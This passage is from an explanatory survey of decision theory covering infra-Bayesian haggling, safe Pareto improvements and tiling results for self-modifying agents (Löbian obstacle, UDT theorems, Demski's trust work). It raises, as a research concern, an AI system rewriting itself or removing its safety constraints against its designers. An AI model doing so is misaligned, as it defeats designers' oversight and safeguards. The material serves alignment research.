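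Dai answered that the situation is not symmetrical, since a few UDT agents among many CDT agents do no better than the rest. This is true, because everyone then defects and earns 1. The CDT minority in Dai's puzzle profits only because the UDT majority cooperates, which a CDT majority would never do. But this asymmetry does not restore the claim that every agent would want to adopt UDT, because a member of a small, separate group would lose by joining the larger one.

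### Haggling

Kosoy proposed that infra-Bayesian agents could reach agreements by lowering their demands over a long series of games. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a post based on her draft, sets out a simplified version:

1. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others respond to it. It starts with the one that promises it the highest guaranteed payoff.
2. It plays the best policy under that hypothesis until the others do something the hypothesis rules out.
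3. It then moves to the next most promising hypothesis, which usually means accepting less.
4. When the demands of some group of agents are low enough for the group to guarantee them whatever outsiders do, its members settle on a joint pattern of play. The others go on lowering their demands.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players begin by defecting, since each hopes the other will cooperate and let it earn 3. When this soon fails, they begin to lower their demands. If both do so at the same pace, they should settle into steady cooperation and earn 2 each. If one is slightly slower to lower its demands, it may end up defecting in, say, one round in ten while the other always cooperates, so it averages 2.1 and the other averages 1.8. If one lowers its demands much faster, it may come to accept 1, the amount it can guarantee by defecting, before the other is ready to compromise, in which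 case both defect.

Kosoy first told Dai that such agents converge to Pareto-efficient outcomes, in which nobody could do better without somebody else doing worse. While answering his questions about the CDT minority, she realised that this was not true in general. She withdrew the claim, along with her statement that hagglers in Dai's three-player version of the puzzle always reach an efficient outcome.

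She still expects every haggler to get at least what it could guarantee on its own. If a game has only one efficient outcome, she expects hagglers to find it. In other two-player games, she expects an efficient outcome if the players take about the same time to come down from their highest demand to their guaranteed minimum. Two similar hagglers playing Chicken with the payoffs above would take turns swerving and average 2.5 each.

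With three players, haggling can stop too early. Suppose Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. If their requests are (3, 3, 1) or (1, 1, 3), they each get what they asked for. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get 2 each and Charlie gets nothing. Any other requests leave everyone with nothing. If all three start by asking for 3 and then lower their requests to 2 at the same time, Alice and Bob get 2 each and have no reason to go lower. Charlie gets nothing, although (3, 3, 1) would have been better for all three.

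In Dai's three-player version, Omega picks two of three programs at random to play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which opponent it faces. Kosoy expects three identical hagglers to cooperate. If one lowers its demands much more slowly than the other two, those two may cooperate while the slow one defects, just as a CDT agent would. Her answer to the puzzle was therefore that a CDT agent could become a suitably slow haggler and be no worse off. If all three lower their demands at very different speeds, they may all defect.

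Kosoy points out that choosing how fast to lower one's demands is itself like playing Chicken. A player who concedes slowly does well against one who concedes quickly, so each would like to be the slower. She argues that no theory can remove this problem. Any sensible agent swerves for a rock that cannot swerve. If an ideal decision theory existed and always led to a single outcome, two agents following it would have to share the gains from Chicken equally. The rock would then do better against such an agent than another follower of the theory would.

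The case for haggling is still informal. In a review of the post, Kosoy wrote that it does not yet contain even a rigorous conjecture. The simplified version also assumes that agents can always recover from a failed experiment. This excludes fatal crashes and opponents who respond to a single defection by defecting forever.

### Making conflict less costly

As Levine describes their work, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask whether people who delegate a game to agents can change the agents' options and incentives so that none of these people does worse, without having to predict how the agents will play. They call such a change a safe Pareto improvement.

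For example, suppose two owners send agents to play Chicken with the payoffs above. The owners could fit foam bumpers to the cars, so that each owner loses 1 instead of 10 in a crash. Bumpers alone would not be safe, because agents with less to lose may dare more often, and an owner whose agent used to win might now end up in a crash. So the owners also instruct their agents to choose as if a crash still meant a loss of 10. The agents then face the same decision as before and crash with the same probability c, but each owner is better off by 9c on average. This gain is never negative, so the owners do not need to know c.

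The guarantee holds only if the agents treat the two games alike because the games have the same structure, and if both owners give the agreed instruction. By the earlier calculation, an agent that counts a crash as −10 dares only if it thinks the other will dare with probability below 2/13. If one owner secretly tells its agent to count a crash as −1, that agent will dare whenever this probability is below 1/2. The owners therefore need some way to check each other's instructions.

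The method doesn't change how the agents play the original contest. If one agent would have dared while the other swerved, they still do, and the owner of the agent that swerves still gets 1. The method also needs a harmless substitute for the conflict, which may not exist. If several substitutes are available and each is better for a different owner, the owners have to bargain over which to use.

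*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, 2024) summarises a result by DiGiovanni and colleagues about whether the parties would adopt such improvements voluntarily. They conclude that if agents are transparent enough to each other, each has an incentive to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. Transparency would also help with the secret instruction, since an agent that could read the other's code would see which payoff for a crash the other was using.

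## Whether an agent would keep its own decision rule

An agreement between programs that read each other's code is unreliable if either program will later rewrite itself. A safeguard that a designer builds into an agent is unreliable for the same reason if the agent will rewrite itself. Researchers therefore ask which agents would keep their own decision rule if they could change it.

Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a collection of agent-moments, one for each decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given some set of possible modifications, it would not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if an agent's earlier moments trust its later ones to keep those properties, which then repeat over time as tiles repeat across a floor. A property rarely tiles alone. For example, if an agent keeps a safety rule only because of how it forms beliefs, its way of forming beliefs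 has to tile as well.

### Rules that recommend their own replacement

A decision theory that recommends switching to a different one seems inconsistent, so tiling can be used as a test of rationality. CDT fails this test in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that Omega will examine it on Tuesday and offer it the boxes on Wednesday. If the agent leaves itself alone, it will take both boxes, and Omega will probably leave the opaque one empty. If it rewrites itself on Monday to take one box, Omega will examine the rewritten agent and probably put the million in the opaque box. CDT recommends the rewrite because it causes the favourable prediction.

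If Omega examined the agent on Sunday instead, nothing the agent does on Monday can affect the boxes, and rewriting itself to take one box would only cost it $1,000. The agent therefore makes that change only when the forecast depends on an examination after the rewrite. For the same reason, it will cooperate with copies made after Monday but defect against a twin made on Sunday. It seems arbitrary for the right choice to depend on when the agent first had a chance to edit its code. A defender of CDT can answer that the date matters because the edit can only affect what happens after it.

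EDT takes one box in Newcomb's problem, but an EDT agent would not always keep its own decision rule. In Parfit's hitchhiker, an EDT agent stranded in the desert would edit its code, if it could, so that it would pay the driver after the rescue, because EDT would otherwise refuse to pay at that point.

How much these failures count against a theory depends on what the theory is for. Someone who judges acts and procedures separately, as MacAskill does, can accept that CDT identifies the right acts and still recommend building agents that follow another rule. Passing the test also proves little on its own, because even a program that never considers changing its code would pass.

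The question matters in practice because AI systems may be able to change themselves or influence the people who maintain them. *Seeking Collaborators* argues that if a system would remove its safety constraints given the chance, its designers are in effect fighting it. A commenter there preferred to study systems whose learning algorithm stays fixed, which might be easier to prove things about. Demski replied that if we don't understand the algorithm, we cannot rule out that training has produced agents inside the system with their own views on self-improvement.

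### The Löbian obstacle

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling formally in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Their work concerns agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent takes an action only if its proof system T proves that the action is safe, and is considering a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. The agent cannot check in advance everything the successor might do, so it needs a general proof that the successor's actions will be safe. The difficulty arises as follows:

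1. The successor will take an action a only if T proves "a is safe".
2. The agent therefore needs T to prove, for every a, "if T proves that a is safe, then a is safe".
3. By Löb's theorem, T proves this conditional only for actions that it already proves safe.
4. If T proved it for every action, including one that is provably unsafe, T would be inconsistent.

The agent therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, although it relies on T for every decision. It can trust a successor that uses a weaker system, if T includes an axiom that everything the weaker system proves is true. But that successor's own successor must use a still weaker system. An agent that starts with ten such layers of trust can approve only ten generations.

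### Proving that a proof will exist

In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) avoids the obstacle in a simple case adapted from a problem of Slepnev's. A program is asked either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts a given program as its successor. Its designer wants it to accept the chocolate, and to accept a wide range of successors as long as every chain of successors will keep accepting chocolate.

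The obvious program accepts the chocolate, and accepts a successor Y if T proves that Y is good. Y is "good" if every finite chain of accepted successors starting with Y accepts the chocolate. For the program to accept its own copy, T would have to prove "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good" for every Y. The Löbian obstacle again prevents this, so the program rejects its own copy.

Payor changes the definition. Writing □ for "T proves", a program X now counts as good′ if

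X accepts the chocolate, and for every Y, if X accepts Y, then □good′(Y).

The definition can refer to itself because it does so only inside a statement about what T proves. The new program accepts Y exactly when □good′(Y). When it considers its own copy, the condition on successors becomes "if □good′(Y), then □good′(Y)". T can prove this trivial statement, so the program accepts its copy. The program has shown that a proof will exist whenever a later program accepts a successor, without having to show in advance that such proofs are correct.

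The new program also accepts the old one and every successor that the old one would have accepted. But it rejects a program that needs only a proof that a proof of good′(Y) exists. Accepting that program would require inferring "T proves it" from "T proves that T proves it", and T cannot do this in general. Payor calls the method brittle and notes that someone had proposed the idea at least 13 years earlier. The method also relies on trusting T from outside the program, because a good′ program is sure to have chocolate-accepting successors only if T is sound. A designer who builds a program around T presumably already believes that T is sound, but the program cannot prove it.

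### Comparing successors by expected utility

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, though he did not prove a tiling result. An agent that maximises expected utility can also rely on its future self without proof that this self is reliable. Suppose the agent thinks its future self has a 95% chance of choosing well, while a particular rewrite would force a choice with a 90% chance of being good. If nothing else is at stake, the agent leaves its future self alone.

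A commenter on Payor's post suggested accepting a small chance of failure in each generation, if the chances shrink fast enough. If the first successor has a 0.5% chance of failing and each later one has half the chance of the one before, the total is at most 1% no matter how many successors there are. Payor replied that an agent would need a reason to trust those probabilities. He considers logical inductors the best available source of that trust, since they learn to trust their own future prices, though only in the long run. He also thinks whatever works with probabilities could be made to work in logic.

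Demski, by contrast, told a commenter on *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach, because it seems better to prove that a whole system is safe than to prove this for every action. Löb's theorem can still affect agents that use probabilities, however. An agent that gives probability zero to whatever it can refute fails the probabilistic version of Troll Bridge, so an agent also has to combine its proofs and probabilities in the right way.

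### The theorem for UDT 1.1

The tiling theorems that Demski and colleagues sketched for UDT use a formalism in which some actions modify the agent itself, forcing it to respond in certain ways to certain observations. Each self-modifying action has a counterpart that looks the same to everyone else but does not modify the agent. For example, a robot that can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron can also pretend to rewire them.

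Every policy has an effective version with the same outward behaviour and no self-modification. One can find it by replacing a self-modifying action with its harmless counterpart, writing in the responses that action would have forced, and repeating until no self-modifying actions are left. If the agent in the problem of the red and green buttons has a soldering iron, for example, one policy is to press green in the first round while rewiring itself to press green in the second. The effective version is to press green in the first round while pretending to rewire itself, and then press green again in the second.

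The formalism requires this process to always end in a single answer, which rules out endless loops of modifications. It also assumes that modifications always work and cannot depend on the agent's previous policy.

The theorem for UDT 1.1 needs one assumption, Policy Fairness: policies with the same effective version have the same expected utility. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an environment could otherwise punish agents simply for staying as they are. Let π be any policy that includes self-modification, and write eff(π) for its effective version. Since eff(π) contains no self-modification, it is its own effective version. Policy Fairness then gives

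E_p(u | π\* = π) = E_p(u | π\* = eff(π)).

Every self-modifying policy therefore has an equally good alternative without self-modification, so a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though it might still do so in a tie.

Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because UDT 1.1 chooses every response in one calculation. Any change the agent might want to make to a later response is already in the policy it chooses, so no earlier self has to rely on a later self's judgement. They prefer to follow the Vingean Principle, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. It requires a tiling result to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do and so must base its trust on the successor's general properties. For example, a chess player might trust a stronger player's skill without being able to guess their next move.

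### Two theorems for UDT 1.0

UDT 1.0 is a better test of this principle because it chooses each response separately while uncertain about the others. However, it can prefer to modify itself. In the button problem, let q be the agent's probability of pressing green in the other round. If q is 0.2, pressing red is worth $5 × 0.8 = $4 and pressing green is worth $10 × 0.2 = $2. Pressing green while rewiring itself to press green again is worth $10, so the agent chooses to rewire itself.

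The first theorem for UDT 1.0 excludes such cases by adding an assumption called Policy Coordination to Policy Fairness. Under this assumption, if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good when judged separately. The button problem violates Policy Coordination when q is 0.2, because pressing green twice is the best policy but pressing green once looks worse than pressing red. To prove the theorem, suppose the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action. By Policy Fairness, the effective version of its policy is just as good overall. By Policy Coordination, the harmless action in that version is then at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the supposition.

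Policy Coordination does nearly all the work here. Demski and colleagues call it "bold and unjustifiable", since it has the agent trust its decisions because it already believes they are good. Their main theorem replaces both assumptions with five others, in which the agent reasons about its own decision rule:

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | Each self-modifying action changes one response, to a different observation, and does not force another self-modification. |
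| Fine-Grained Fairness | A self-modifying action is worth what its harmless counterpart would be worth if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | Consider the best pair of responses to two observations. Even if the agent knows only that its second response will be the one from this pair, it must expect at least the pair's full value. |
| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the response that looks best by itself is also the one from the best pair. |
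| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know what its responses will be. |

The proof compares a self-modifying action with the best ordinary action:

1. By Limited Self-Modification and Fine-Grained Fairness, the self-modifying action is worth the same as a pair of responses: its harmless counterpart now, and the forced response to the other observation.
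2. This pair is worth no more than the best pair whose first member is an ordinary action.
3. By Faith in Joint Argmax, the agent can expect at least as much from an ordinary action now if it knows only that its other response will come from the best pair.
4. By Action Coordination, that other response is the one that looks best by itself.
5. By Knowledge of Decision Procedure, the agent already expects to give that response, so supposing that it will do so changes nothing.
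6. The self-modifying action is therefore worth no more than the best ordinary action.

This theorem satisfies the Vingean Principle in form, because the agent doesn't need to know what its other response will be. An earlier version in the paper's appendix required that learning one response would never change which other response was best. The button problem always violates that condition, since an agent that learned that it would press red in one round should press red in the other. Action Coordination requires only that green looks best by itself, which it does when q is above one third.

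### Knowing the value of an unknown choice

The argument now depends mostly on Faith in Joint Argmax. Suppose q is 0.9 because the agent is not quite sure which pair of presses its calculation will rank highest. Pressing green is then worth $9, while pressing green and rewiring itself to press green again is worth $10. The agent therefore prefers to rewire itself, even though it would have pressed green again anyway. Faith in Joint Argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value "my other response will be the one from the best pair" at $10 before it knows which response that is.

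Such doubt would be unreasonable in a choice between two buttons, but it is normal in harder problems. Demski and colleagues compare the assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. They call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent does not have to know its future actions but must judge their value as accurately as if it did.

They also criticise the limits on self-modification, which they expect future theorems to relax but not remove, because an agent that learns from experience can never see all the consequences of a permanent change to itself. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations. Paul Christiano and others have developed a form of probability that can refer to itself in this way without contradiction, but it is not computationally feasible. Demski and colleagues hope that Bayesian logical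 induction, with some further conditions, will lead to a more realistic theorem.

An unsigned note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with an assumption that allows an error of up to ε. The agent then prefers a self-modifying action by at most ε. This bound holds because the original proof uses Faith in Joint Argmax only once, and an error at that step carries over unchanged to the conclusion. In the last example ε is $1, which is the amount the agent gains by rewiring itself.

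The note then argues that the kind of promise-testing agent described by Oesterheld and colleagues can learn to make the average error approach zero. This argument needs stronger conditions. One is that the agent's response to one observation gives no information about its response to another, which is doubtful when the same program produces both. The note proposes alternatives, including one that requires the agent to explore.

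*Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* gives an earlier argument that relies on the agent always choosing the policy with the highest expected utility, so the argument fails for an agent that sometimes explores instead. But it also needs well-defined estimates for actions the agent would not otherwise take, and exploration is the usual way to get them.

### Actions that might disrupt the agent

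Demski wrote a second paper on the subject, *Communication & Trust* (2025). According to Demski's *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (2025), it grew out of Scott Garrabrant's suggestion that communication between instances of UDT might improve the theorems. Demski began with an informal proof that was wrong, and wrote several drafts while testing how much the language model Claude 4 could help with the details.

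Demski (2026), in *Understanding Trust Project Update*, calls the second paper an incremental improvement. The first paper treats self-modifying actions as a separate class whose effects are known and certain. In the second, the agent believes every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the position of a physical agent like Emmy, because a physical agent cannot neatly separate the actions that might change how it thinks from those that can't. For example, a robot that climbs a ladder might fall and damage its processor.

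Demski plans to leave updatelessness aside in his next project and model trust between two logical inductors that update on what they learn, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. One inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, the other represents the progress of AI, and Demski wants to work out when one should trust the other. In the UDT theorems, the agent uses a single prior to evaluate both the decision to modify and the response that would be modified, so the two agent-moments never disagree about the facts. People and AI systems may disagree about the facts and may also use different concepts to describe them. Demski hopes that condensation, Sam Eisenstat's recent theory of concepts, will make it possible to define trust between agents whose concepts differ or change.
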